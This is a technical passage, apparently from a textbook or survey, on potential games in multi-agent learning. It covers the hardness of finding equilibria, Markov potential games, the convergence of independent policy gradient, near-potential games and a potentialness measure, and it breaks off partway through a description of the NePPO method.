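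Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, prove that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PLS-complete problem, which limits every learning rule whose rounds require little computation. If agents following such a rule always reached a pure equilibrium in polynomially many rounds, a computer could find one in polynomial time by simulating them. When agents play best responses in turn, the limit doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that no such algorithm exists, because some congestion games have exponentially long sequences of best responses.

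Letting agents randomise probably does not make an equilibrium easy to find. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that finding any equilibrium of a congestion game, pure or mixed, is as hard as any problem in both PLS and PPAD, a class that includes finding fixed points of continuous functions. They ask how self-interested agents could be expected to converge to an equilibrium that a specially designed central algorithm cannot find.

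Their proof used games with a complicated structure, so the problem might still have been easier for ordinary traffic. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, September 2026) proves the same hardness even for travellers choosing routes through a network where each road's delay is proportional to the number of its users.

These results concern the worst case and, for mixed equilibria, exact solutions. Many practical games do not have this problem. Suppose 100 drivers use a network of 50 roads, and every delay is a whole number of minutes up to 60. Rosenthal's potential is then at most 50 × 100 × 60 = 300,000, and each improving move lowers it by at least 1, so drivers who switch routes one at a time stop switching within 300,000 moves. The same limit applies to fractional delays if drivers ignore any saving of less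 than a minute. Exponentially long sequences of moves require delays of vastly different sizes.

Ignoring small *percentage* savings does not help in the same way. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* considers agents who move only if they can cut their cost by some factor, such as one half. Finding a joint action where no agent can is still PLS-complete, because an agent with a tiny cost can keep moving while barely changing the potential.

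Best responses also converge quickly when each agent uses only one resource at a time, as the two robots do. Such an agent never adds payoffs together, so its choices depend only on their order. With n agents and m resources, there are at most nm different payoffs, and we can replace each with its rank. Rosenthal's potential is then a sum of n ranks, which is at most n²m, and every improving move raises it by at least 1. Ten robots choosing among five sites therefore stop within 500 moves.

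Fabrikant and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a pure equilibrium in polynomial time when all travellers share the same origin and destination. But the algorithm computes the equilibrium centrally, and drivers who respond to traffic on their own may take longer to reach one.

### Experiments with minimum effort

If people learn somewhat as log-linear learners do, the potential might predict which equilibrium they reach. Monderer and Shapley looked for evidence in experiments that the economist John Van Huyck and colleagues had published in 1990. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which we can think of as effort, and received

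a × (the lowest number anyone chose) − b × (own number) + a constant.

Any outcome where all players choose the same number is an equilibrium, as long as a > b ≥ 0. Raising only your own number does not raise the lowest one, and lowering it costs you more than it saves. With a at 20 cents, b at 10 cents and a constant of 60 cents, each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1.

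An exact potential is a × (the lowest number) − b × (the sum of all the numbers). If all n players choose k, it equals (a − nb) × k. The potential counts the benefit of a higher minimum once, although every player receives it, but counts everyone's effort. Its prediction therefore depends on the size of the group:

| Treatment | Potential when all choose k | Prediction | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
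| 14 to 16 players, a = 2b | falls as k rises | 1 | The minimum soon fell to 1, and most players ended up choosing 1 |
| 14 to 16 players, b = 0 | rises with k | 7 | Nearly all moved to 7 |
| 2 players, a = 2b | the same for every k | none | Most fixed pairs reached 7, while players with changing partners did not settle |

The potential gave the correct prediction in both treatments where it made one. In the first, it predicted the equilibrium that was worst for everyone. Predicting the equilibrium with the highest payoffs would have been wrong there, although it might seem the natural choice for reasonable people.

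This evidence is still thin. When effort is free, a player can never lose by choosing 7, so almost any theory predicts the second result. Only one treatment is a real test, and caution would explain its result equally well, because a player who chooses 1 is sure of $0.70 whatever 13 or more strangers do. Neither caution nor the potential explains why most fixed pairs reached 7. Monderer and Shapley warned that the match might be a coincidence, and they did not explain why players would maximise a function that none of them had reason to care about.

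## Potential functions when actions change the state of the world

In the games so far, the same joint action always gave the same payoffs. In many systems, though, payoffs also depend on a state that the agents' actions change. A robot that drives to a site starts its next move from there, and a radio that transmits has less battery left for later. Each agent then has to weigh an action's immediate payoff against its effect on later payoffs.

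### Markov games and long-run returns

The standard model for this setting is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step, the agents observe the world's state s and choose a joint action a. Each agent i receives a reward rᵢ(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a.

An agent's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. Its utility is now its expected discounted return,

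Vᵢ(s, π) = E[rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ · rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² · rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10. A joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent can raise its return from any state by changing its own policy alone.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a game a Markov potential game if it has a function Φ such that, for every agent i, every state s and all policies,

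Vᵢ(s, π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s, π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

This is the definition of an exact potential with policies in place of actions and returns in place of payoffs. Φ has to match the change in an agent's whole future return, and need not match the change in any single reward. As before, each agent's return splits into a common part and a part that its own policy cannot affect:

Vᵢ(s, π) = Φ(s, π) + Dᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ).

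Every Markov potential game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. We can find one by starting from a joint policy that maximises Φ and replacing the agents' randomised policies one at a time. With the others' policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, which always has an optimal policy without randomisation. Switching to that policy leaves the agent's return unchanged, so Φ stays at its maximum.

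### A potential in every state is not enough

A Markov game can lack a potential even when the rewards in each state form a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a game in which the agents' actions do not affect the current rewards. In state 1, agent 1 receives 2 and agent 2 receives nothing. In state 2, agent 2 receives 2 and agent 1 receives nothing. Each agent plays heads or tails. If their choices match, the state stays the same, and if they differ, it switches.

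Within each state, the rewards are constant, so any constant is a potential. But agent 1 wants the world in state 1 and agent 2 wants it in state 2, so they are playing matching pennies over the next state. The four-step test confirms this. Let γ be 0.9, start in state 1, and suppose both agents always play heads in state 2, so the world stays there. If the coins match in state 1, the returns are 20 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. If they differ, the returns are 2 and 18. Starting from two heads, agent 2 gains 18 by switching to tails, and agent 1 then gains 18 by doing the same. Each gains another 18 when they switch back to heads in the same order. The gains sum to 72 instead of 0. Because every step in this cycle is an improvement, no potential of any kind exists.

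The agents do not need to disagree about where to go for an exact potential to fail. In another example from Leonardos and colleagues, two agents each choose X or Y. If both choose X, they play the same game again at the next step. Otherwise the game moves to a state where both receive nothing forever. The rewards are:

| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays X | 5, 2 | −1, −2 |
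| Agent 1 plays Y | −5, −4 | 1, 4 |

For a single step, this is a potential game. If both agents start at X, then agent 2 switches, agent 1 switches, agent 2 switches back and agent 1 switches back, the gains to the agent switching each time are −4, 2, −8 and 10, which sum to 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the returns are the same as the rewards except when both agents always play X, where they rise to 50 for agent 1 and 20 for agent 2. The gains around the cycle are now −22, 2, −8 and 55, which sum to 27, so the returns have no exact potential function.

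The 27 comes from the parts of the rewards that each agent cannot affect within a single step. When both play X, this part is 1 for agent 1 and −2 for agent 2. An agent that plays X keeps the game going, so it keeps collecting its own part, which over the whole future adds 9 to agent 1's return and subtracts 18 from agent 2's. An agent's policy therefore affects this part of its return, and by a different amount for each agent, so no single function can match the changes in both returns. The game still has an ordinal potential, because each agent's preferences between its policies are the same as in the one-step game.

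Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state that is not a potential game. In Leonardos and colleagues' example, the agents play matching pennies, a zero-sum game, then pass through a step with no choices where each receives what the other got, divided by γ. If agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2, it loses 1/γ one step later, which is worth 1 after discounting. The two payments cancel, so the choice of heads or tails doesn't affect either agent's return. The agents then play an ordinary potential game for some time, and return to matching pennies with a probability they cannot influence. Checking the states one at a time can therefore wrongly suggest that the whole game has a potential or that it lacks one.

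### Conditions that guarantee a potential

Even when the rewards in every state form a potential game, an agent may still be able to change the total of its Dᵢ terms by steering the world into different states. Several conditions prevent this.

In the simplest case, all agents receive the same reward at every step, so there are no Dᵢ terms and Φ is the shared return. A designer can always arrange this for programmed agents by giving each one the team utility, although agents in a large system have difficulty learning from it.

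Another sufficient condition is that the agents' actions do not affect the state transitions. For example, drivers choosing routes while the weather changes meet this condition if the state includes only the weather. The sequence of states is then the same whatever the agents do, and Φ is the expected discounted sum of the potentials in those states. Most robots do not meet this condition, because a robot's position is part of the state and the robot's actions change its position.

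A third possibility is decoupled dynamics, where each agent's actions affect only its own local state, and the agents are linked only through their rewards. Robots moving around a building fit this description unless they can block each other's way. For this setting, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, require a potential at each step whose change matches the change in an agent's reward when that agent's state and action both change.

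Each agent must also choose its actions using only its own information, as in Jordan and Kamgarpour's model. If agent 2 can see agent 1's position and helps only when agent 1 stands in a certain place, agent 1 can influence how much help it receives, and the game can lose its exact potential. A similar pattern appears in linear-quadratic games, a standard model in control engineering with linear motion and quadratic costs. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) cites work by Hosseinirad and colleagues showing that exact potentials can be restrictive in these games when every agent reacts to the full state, and that decoupled dynamics and information allow more of them.

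Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also lists separable rewards combined with transitions that do not depend on the current state. Rewards are separable if they are the sum of a term for the state and a term for the joint action. This condition is not sufficient by itself. If we change the first counterexample so that matching coins always lead to state 1 and differing coins always lead to state 2, the rewards depend only on the state and the transitions only on the actions, yet the agents are still playing matching pennies. The condition is sufficient if the game in which each agent's payoff is its immediate reward from the joint action plus its discounted value of the next state is also a potential game.

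These conditions also limit the use of marginal-contribution utilities. Suppose two robots are both watching a site worth 10 per step, so each has a marginal contribution of 0. Robot 1 can lock robot 2 out, which reduces W by 1 once. From the next step on, nobody would watch the site without robot 1, so robot 1's marginal contribution is 10 per step. With γ = 0.9, locking robot 2 out raises robot 1's return from 0 to 89 and lowers the return on W from 100 to 99. Robot 1's reward is perfectly aligned with W within each step, but robot 1 has changed the state in which the designer calculates the subtracted term, the value of W without robot 1. Wolpert and Tumer's effect sets address this problem.

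### How independent policy gradient climbs the potential

In independent learning, each agent improves its own return and treats the others as part of its environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that an agent faces a single-agent problem only while the other agents' policies are fixed. If they are all learning, each agent's problem keeps changing. Independent learning can still work in a Markov potential game, because all the agents are increasing the same potential function.

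In independent policy gradient, each agent keeps a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state, and all the agents repeat these steps at the same time:

1. They act for a while with their current policies. Each records the states, its own actions and its own rewards.
2. Each agent estimates the gradient of its return, which is how much the return would change with a small change in each of its probabilities. One estimate multiplies the total reward from the run by the sum of the gradients of log πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps.
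3. Each agent adds the gradient, multiplied by a small step size η, to its probabilities.
4. The results may no longer be valid probabilities, so each agent replaces them with the nearest ones that are.

The method climbs Φ because Dᵢ does not depend on agent i's own policy, so Vᵢ and Φ have the same gradient with respect to agent i's probabilities. When every agent takes a step along its own gradient, the group takes a step along the gradient of Φ. Correcting each agent's probabilities separately has the same effect as correcting them all together. No agent needs to know Φ or see another agent's policy.

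Small steps prevent the cycle in which the two robots with marginal-contribution utilities kept switching sites together. Suppose each robot starts with probability 1 for site A and 0 for site B. With its partner at A, a robot's payoff is 0 at A and 4 at B, so a step size of 0.02 changes its probabilities to 1 and 0.08. The nearest pair that sums to 1 is 0.96 and 0.04. Both robots are now slightly more likely to choose B, and the expected W has risen from 10 to 10.3.

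For the general case, Leonardos and colleagues prove that Φ never falls if the step size is (1 − γ)³/(2nγA), where n is the number of agents and A is the largest number of actions that any agent has. They also show that the agents are at an equilibrium wherever the gradient of Φ is zero, provided that they visit every state. This is because each agent faces a single-agent problem when the others' policies are fixed, and in such a problem a policy is optimal if no small change can improve it.

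However, the robots in the example may not reach the best outcome. If they start with exactly equal probabilities and follow exact gradients, they stay equal and approach a probability of 5/7 for A, where the expected W is only about 11.1. This equilibrium is unstable, because any small difference between the robots grows until they separate and W reaches 14. Random errors in the estimated gradients would normally create such a difference.

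Leonardos and colleagues tested the method on eight agents who each choose one of four places and prefer crowded ones. If more than four choose the same place, the game moves to a state where everyone's reward is much lower, and it returns only when no place has more than two agents. In every run, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best places, and to spread out two to each place if they reached the bad state. The step size was about 6,000 times larger than the theory allows. The game also doesn't meet any of the simple conditions for a potential, because the agents' actions determine the transitions between states and their rewards differ from one another. The method may therefore work beyond the cases the theorem covers.

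### How long learning takes

Researchers measure progress by the equilibrium gap, the most any agent could add to its return by changing only its own policy. Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents with exact gradients reach a gap of ε within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². When the agents estimate gradients from their own play, this bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶.

The constants in these bounds are large. For eight agents with four actions, two states, a γ of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, the bound for exact gradients is at least 10¹⁵ iterations, even if Φ never exceeds 1. The bound also grows with the square of a mismatch coefficient, which compares how often a policy visits each state with the probability of starting there. If the agents start in some important state only once in a million runs, the coefficient can reach a million.

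*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) studies a variant that multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of how well the action does, instead of adding a gradient. It proves that the agents converge to an equilibrium with a fixed step size, but gives no rate. In its experiments, the variant converged faster than ordinary policy gradient in two settings.

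Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, later proved that this variant eventually needs only a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε, the same order as for a single agent. Agents must be able to evaluate their policies exactly, and each agent's best action must stay ahead of its second best by some minimum δ. For games with one state and a potential between 0 and 1, the average gap over K iterations is at most

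(2/K) · (1 + 2√n/(cδ)),

where c is the smallest probability that any agent ever gives to its best actions. For two agents with c and δ both at 0.1, about 5,700 iterations are enough for an average gap of 0.1. If c is 0.0001, the number rises to about 5.7 million. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that c can be arbitrarily small, when the agents are far from equilibrium but their policies barely change. In a game with one state, the method is the multiplicative weights rule, which can take exponentially long to get near an equilibrium.

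More recent work has reduced the amount of data that agents need. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) proves bounds proportional to 1/ε⁴ when agents can query a simulator from any state, and 1/ε⁵ when they learn only from their own play. The results cover a wider class of games, including ones that reward agents for exploring evenly or imitating an expert.

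Both settings let the agents collect many samples before each update. Etesami also considers agents that learn without pauses or resets. At each step, each agent sees one realised cost and updates its policy only for the current state. Over a run of length T, the average gap shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/15), or to T^(−1/4) if the agents hold their policies fixed while sampling. These bounds hold with high probability and do not contain the mismatch coefficient. They also apply to Markov α-potential games, where one function matches the changes in return only to within an error α.

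The table shows how much longer learning must last, according to each bound, to halve the gap.

| Source | Information | Time or data for a gap of ε | Factor to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients | 1/ε² | 4 |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Own play | 1/ε⁶ | 64 |
| Sun and colleagues | Exact evaluation, minimum δ | 1/ε | 2 |
| Barakat and colleagues | Simulator | 1/ε⁴ | 16 |
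| Barakat and colleagues | Own play | 1/ε⁵ | 32 |
| Etesami | Own costs, policies fixed while sampling | 1/ε⁴ | 16 |
| Etesami | One cost per step, no pauses | 1/ε^7.5 | 181 |

The rows rest on different assumptions, so they are not a ranking. Barakat and colleagues assume that the agents visit every state with positive probability under every joint policy, which holds if the game can start in any state. If some states are very unlikely starting points, the constants can again be huge. Etesami's bounds contain terms that do not shrink with time, including one for how strongly a single agent's action can change the transitions. The bounds are therefore most useful when each agent has little influence on the state, as in Etesami's example of many users sending jobs to shared machines.

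### The quality of the equilibrium

None of these rates guarantees a good equilibrium. In the earlier example, two people choose between meeting at the park (worth 2 to each) and at the station (worth 1). If one goes to the park with probability q, the other expects 2q there and 1 − q at the station, so the park is better only if q is above 1/3. If both start below 1/3, policy gradient takes them to the station, even though they have identical interests.

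In 2021, Leonardos and colleagues left open the question of the price of anarchy in Markov potential games. Etesami's review mentions later results by Zhang and colleagues for games with decoupled dynamics. Equilibria can fall further short of the best joint outcome than in a one-shot game, because the agents may settle on policies that never visit the states where cooperation would benefit them. Requiring exploration ensures that they learn about those states, but it does not help if they could benefit there only by changing their policies together.

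### Agents that see only part of the state

The methods above assume that every agent observes the full state. A robot with a noisy sensor does not, and its best action may depend on everything it has seen and done so far. This makes the general problem intractable even for a single agent. When there are several agents, they also have different information.

Jordan and Kamgarpour show that independent learning can still work when the dynamics are decoupled. Each agent has its own hidden state, receives its own noisy observations of it, and does not communicate with the others. The main assumption is filter stability, which means that the influence of old information on an agent's beliefs shrinks by at least a fraction ρ at each step. An agent can then treat its last m observations and the actions between them as if they were the state, and ignore anything older.

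In a game of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, using windows of m observations changes the returns by at most 4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1). With 10 steps and a ρ of 0.9, a window of five observations keeps this error to at most 0.04. With a ρ of 0.5, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take a window of 13, which is longer than the game. The substitute game with windows as states does not generally have an exact potential, but changes in a single function match the agents' changes in return to within twice this error.

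Each agent plays many episodes with its current policy, mixing in some random actions. It uses its own records to estimate which windows follow each other and what rewards they bring. It then works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each window, and shifts its policy part of the way towards those actions. Shifting all the way could make the agents cycle, as the two robots did.

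Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that at least one of the joint policies reached this way is close to an equilibrium, even when agents can switch to policies that use the full history. The required time and data do not grow exponentially with the number of agents. For a fixed ρ, they grow quasi-polynomially with the desired accuracy, which is faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. This is the first such proof for independent learning under partial observation.

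The guarantee is still far from practical. With four actions and four possible observations, a window of five has 262,144 possible values. If every observation has a probability of at least 0.1 in every state and ε is 0.1, the theorem requires more than 10²⁹ episodes per update. It also assumes that the agents' policies visit the windows that matter to a best response often enough, and Jordan and Kamgarpour leave open which games satisfy this. In their simulations of a shared radio channel and a navigation task, the agents converged, and longer windows brought them closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

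### Reward shaping uses a different kind of potential

Reinforcement learning has another technique with a similar name. Potential-based reward shaping adds extra rewards to help agents learn faster, for example by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal. The designer gives each state a number h(s) and adds

γ · h(s′) − h(s)

to the reward whenever the world moves from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

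γh(s₁) − h(s₀) + γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁) + γ³h(s₃) − γ²h(s₂) + …

If h is bounded and the game goes on forever, everything cancels except −h(s₀). In a game that ends, h must be zero at the end. The agents cannot affect the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the equilibria stay the same.

The function h assigns a number to each state, and a designer can choose any h for any game. The potential Φ assigns a number to each joint policy from each starting state. It exists only if, around every cycle of policy changes made by one agent at a time, the gains to the agents making the changes sum to zero. Shaping with h leaves these sums unchanged, so it cannot create a Φ where none existed. In the first counterexample, the gains around the cycle would still sum to 72.

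Shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach by changing how they learn, but it doesn't guarantee a better one. Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, therefore use incentives, such as tolls or payments to taxi drivers, that change the equilibria of Markov potential games themselves. A designer simulates how learning agents respond to a set of incentives, measures the outcome, and uses a search algorithm to choose the next set to try. In one experiment, Mguni and colleagues modified the rewards of 2,000 agents.

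Mguni and colleagues argue that the game remains a Markov potential game after the rewards change. This is correct if every agent receives the same added reward, because the designer can add its discounted sum to Φ. The claim can fail if the added rewards differ. For example, a game with no rewards is a Markov potential game, but rewarding agent 1 in state 1 and agent 2 in state 2 can turn it into the first counterexample.

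## Games that only nearly have a potential

In a game with an exact potential, the agents' gains sum to exactly zero around every four-step cycle, so a small error in one agent's utility can leave the game without an exact potential. Suppose the two robots have marginal-contribution utilities, but robot 1 estimates that site A is worth 10.3 and robot 2 estimates that it is worth 10. Both start at A, robot 2 moves to B, robot 1 follows, and then they return to A in the same order. Their gains are 4, −10.3, 10 and −4, which sum to −0.3, so the game has no exact potential. Agents that learn their utilities from separate experience will almost always disagree in this way.

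Agents' own preferences can cause a similar problem. The game still has a potential if each preference concerns only the agent's own action. For example, if a driver dislikes a road as much as 2 extra minutes of delay, we can add 2 to the potential whenever that driver uses it. But the game usually has no potential if an agent has a preference about what others do and they don't reciprocate, such as when one driver likes to travel with another who does not care.

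### Splitting a game into three parts

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show that every finite game is the sum of three parts:

- In the nonstrategic part, each agent's payoff depends only on what the others do, so it does not affect anyone's choices.
- The potential part has an exact potential.
- In the harmonic part, the gains and losses from all the unilateral changes available at any joint action add up to zero.

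In a harmonic game, if one agent would lose by changing its action, then that agent or another must be able to gain by some other change. A pure equilibrium can therefore exist only where every agent is indifferent among all its actions, which almost never happens.

Suppose two people each choose to go to the park or the station. If they choose the same place, person 1 gets 6 and person 2 gets 2. Otherwise, both get 0.

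| | Payoffs if they meet | Payoffs if they miss each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whole game | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Nonstrategic part | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Potential part | 2, 2 | −2, −2 |
| Harmonic part | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The nonstrategic part is each person's average payoff over their own two actions, with the other person's action fixed. To separate the other two parts, suppose both start at the park. Person 2 leaves and loses 2, person 1 follows and gains 6, person 2 goes back and loses 2, and person 1 follows again and gains 6. These changes sum to 8. Spreading the 8 evenly over the four steps gives the harmonic part, in which the mover gains 2 at each step. The potential part is the remainder, −4, 4, −4 and 4, which sums to zero.

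In the potential part, both people gain 4 by meeting. In the harmonic part, which is matching pennies, person 1 gains 2 by joining person 2, and person 2 gains 2 by getting away. In larger games, a computer uses least squares to find the potential part, which is the potential game whose gains are closest to the original game's.

A game with a harmonic part has no exact potential, but it can still have a weighted one. This one does, with weights of 3 and 1, and the two people will meet if they take turns improving their payoffs. If person 2 instead got −2 from a meeting, the gain from meeting in the potential part would fall from 4 to 2, and the gain per step in the harmonic part would rise from 2 to 4. The game would then have no pure equilibrium.

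### Where learning ends in a near-potential game

In *Dynamics in near-potential games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013) measure how far apart two games are by their maximum pairwise difference. If the games have utilities Uᵢ and Ûᵢ, this is the largest value of

|[Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [Ûᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Ûᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]|

over all agents and all unilateral changes. The meeting game is at a distance of 2 from its potential part. No potential game is closer, because the four gains around the cycle sum to 8 instead of 0, so at least one of them must change by 2 or more. For the two robots with different estimates, the same argument gives a distance of at least 0.075. Convex optimisation, which standard software can do, finds the closest potential game.

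An ordinal potential does not give the same protection against small errors. Candogan and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and θ is a small positive number:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

When players change actions one at a time, each to raise their own payoff, they always end at the bottom right cell, and the game has an ordinal potential. But if the payoff θ changes to −θ, they cycle through all four cells forever, and player 2 gains 2 at one of the steps. The gains around the cycle sum to about 4 in both versions, so neither is close to a game with an exact potential.

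Candogan and colleagues prove that learning in a game close to a potential game leads to approximate equilibria. Suppose the game has h joint actions and is at a distance of at most δ from a potential game. If the agents take turns playing better or best responses, then after a finite time they play only joint actions from which no agent can gain more than δh by changing its own action alone. They may keep moving among these approximate equilibria.

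To see why, suppose the agents never stop. They must eventually repeat a cycle of at most h improving steps. In the potential game, the gains around this cycle would sum to zero. Each real gain differs from the gain for the same step in the potential game by at most δ, so the real gains sum to at most δh. None of them is negative, so no single gain can exceed δh.

In one example, two colleagues can each work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. If both work, each gets 90. If both shirk in the same place, one gets 1 and the other gets −1, which leads to a cycle like the one in matching pennies. Replacing those two payoffs with 0 gives a potential game at a distance of 1 from the original. With that distance and nine joint actions, the colleagues must end where neither can gain more than 9 by switching actions alone. Unless both work, one can gain at least 24 by switching, so both end up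 working.

Other learning rules give similar results. Agents that use log-linear learning at a very low temperature spend almost all their time at joint actions whose potential is within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum. With fictitious play, each colleague works in at least 88 percent of rounds in the long run.

The factor h seriously weakens the bound. Twenty agents with two actions each have about a million joint actions, so guaranteeing that nobody can gain more than 0.1 requires a δ of about one ten-millionth. The bound is loose even in the meeting game, where it is 2 × 4 = 8 but nobody can ever gain more than 6.

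The factor disappears if agents ignore any gain of δ or less. Each move then raises the nearby game's potential, so the agents must eventually stop, at a joint action where no agent can gain more than δ by changing its own action. Any joint action that maximises this potential also has this property. The larger error therefore comes from agents acting on gains that are too small to be reliable.

### Predicting convergence from potentialness

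Most games are not close enough to a potential game for these bounds to help. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Legacci and colleagues (2025) test whether the decomposition can still predict how learning will go. They define

potentialness = size of the potential part ÷ (size of the potential part + size of the harmonic part),

where a part's size is the square root of the sum of its squared gains over all unilateral changes. Potentialness is 1 for games with an exact potential and 0 for purely harmonic ones. In the meeting game, the sizes are 8 and 4, so it is 0.67.

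All agents updated at once using a form of multiplicative weights, and each knew the expected payoff of every action. A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, no agent could improve its payoff by more than about one part in 100 million. The table shows results for some standard games.

| Game | Potentialness | Did learning reach a pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | Yes |
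| Battle of the sexes | 0.94 | Yes |
| Shapley's three-action game | 0.36 | No |
| Jordan's variants of matching pennies | 0 to 0.50 | No |
| Matching pennies | 0.00 | No |

Bichler and colleagues generated a million games at each of several sizes, with random payoffs between 0 and 1. Larger games had lower potentialness on average, and potentialness also varied less among them. Learning rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 and usually converged when it was above 0.6.

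This pattern arises partly because games with higher potentialness more often have a strict pure equilibrium, where any agent that changes its action alone lowers its own payoff. The learning rule can converge only to such an equilibrium. Among games that had one, convergence was still more common at higher potentialness, but its frequency varied widely between games with similar potentialness. Potentialness therefore predicts the average over many games better than the outcome of a single game.

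They also tested auctions and contests with two bidders. The all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, had very low potentialness, and learning failed. Potentialness was much higher, and learning converged, in first-price and second-price auctions and in contests where a higher bid raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. When they mixed each game's potential and harmonic parts in different proportions, learning began to converge at a different level of potentialness for each game, exactly where a strict equilibrium appeared. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are therefore not general thresholds.

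Potentialness rose in every auction and contest tested when bidders did not know each other's values for the prize. This private information also gave the all-pay auction a pure equilibrium, which the learning rule found. The tests were small, with at most four possible values and four bids.

Potentialness also depends on the units of the payoffs. If we measure person 2's payoffs in the meeting game in units one third as large, a payoff of 2 becomes 6 and potentialness rises from 0.67 to 1, even though neither person's best responses change.

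### Markov α-potential games

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, extend the idea to games with changing states. A game is a Markov α-potential game if some function Φ of the joint policy satisfies

|[Vᵢ(s, π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] − [Φ(s, π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]| ≤ α

for every agent, state and unilateral change of policy. With α = 0, this is an exact Markov potential game. In games without states, α plays the same role as the maximum pairwise difference, as *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) points out. That paper uses the idea to prove that two learning rules reach approximate equilibria in networks where some agents want to match their neighbours' actions and others want to do the opposite.

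Guo and colleagues show that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions meets this definition for some α, so the definition is informative only when α is small. For example, if costs lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, changing policies can alter a return by at most 10, so a constant Φ gives an α of 10 for any such game.

A joint policy that maximises Φ is an α-equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than α by changing its own policy. Guo and colleagues estimate α with a semi-infinite linear program, which has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints and gives an upper bound. A cycle of policy changes gives a lower bound. In the earlier game where two agents choose X or Y and can keep playing only if both choose X, the gains around a cycle summed to 27, so α is at least 27/4 = 6.75.

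Sometimes a bound on α follows directly from the rewards. Suppose all the agents share a team reward, and each also gets a private reward between −0.01 and 0.01 at every step. We can take Φ to be the team's return. With γ = 0.9, an agent's discounted private rewards add up to between −0.1 and 0.1, so changing its policy alters their total by at most 0.2, which is therefore an upper bound on α.

Etesami's September 2026 bounds on the average equilibrium gap show how α affects learning. One part of each bound shrinks as learning continues, but another part, due to α, does not. If agents hold their policies fixed while sampling and have no influence on the state, that part is proportional to

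√n · A^(1/3) · α^(1/6) / (1 − γ),

where n is the number of agents and A is the largest number of actions. Take ten agents with four actions each, γ = 0.9 and an α of one millionth. Ignoring an unspecified constant, this part is about 5, half of the largest possible gap. If α is above about 0.00006, the guarantee is no better than knowing that the gap cannot exceed 10. When agents update at every step, the power of α is 2/15, so halving this part requires an α about 181 times smaller.

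The guarantee is much better if Φ is the discounted sum of a single function of the state and the joint action. The part due to α is then just α. However, each agent must learn from estimates of how its actions affect Φ rather than its own costs. A designer may be able to give programmed agents this information, but agents that care about their own costs have less reason to use it.

The permanent term for agents' influence on the state remains even when α is zero. In the same example, this term is about 1, again ignoring a constant, if one agent's action can shift the next state's probabilities by 1 percentage point in total.

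### Near-Potential Policy Optimization

Near-Potential Policy Optimization, or NePPO, does not need a function that fits everywhere. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *NePPO*, look for a Φ that matches the agents' incentives only around the joint policy that it produces. The method repeats these steps:

1. It starts with a candidate Φ that has adjustable parameters w, such as the weight on each agent's reward.
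2. It makes two slightly different versions of Φ by moving w a small distance in a random direction and in the opposite direction.
3. For each version, all the agents train together to maximise Φ as a shared reward. This gives a joint policy π.
4. For each agent i, it trains a best response to the others' policies using the agent's own reward.
5. It estimates how much agent i gains from this deviation and how much Φ falls, and adds the two to get a score Fᵢ.
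6. It combines the agents' scores into a smooth approximation of the highest one, compares the two versions, and moves w towards the version with the lower result.

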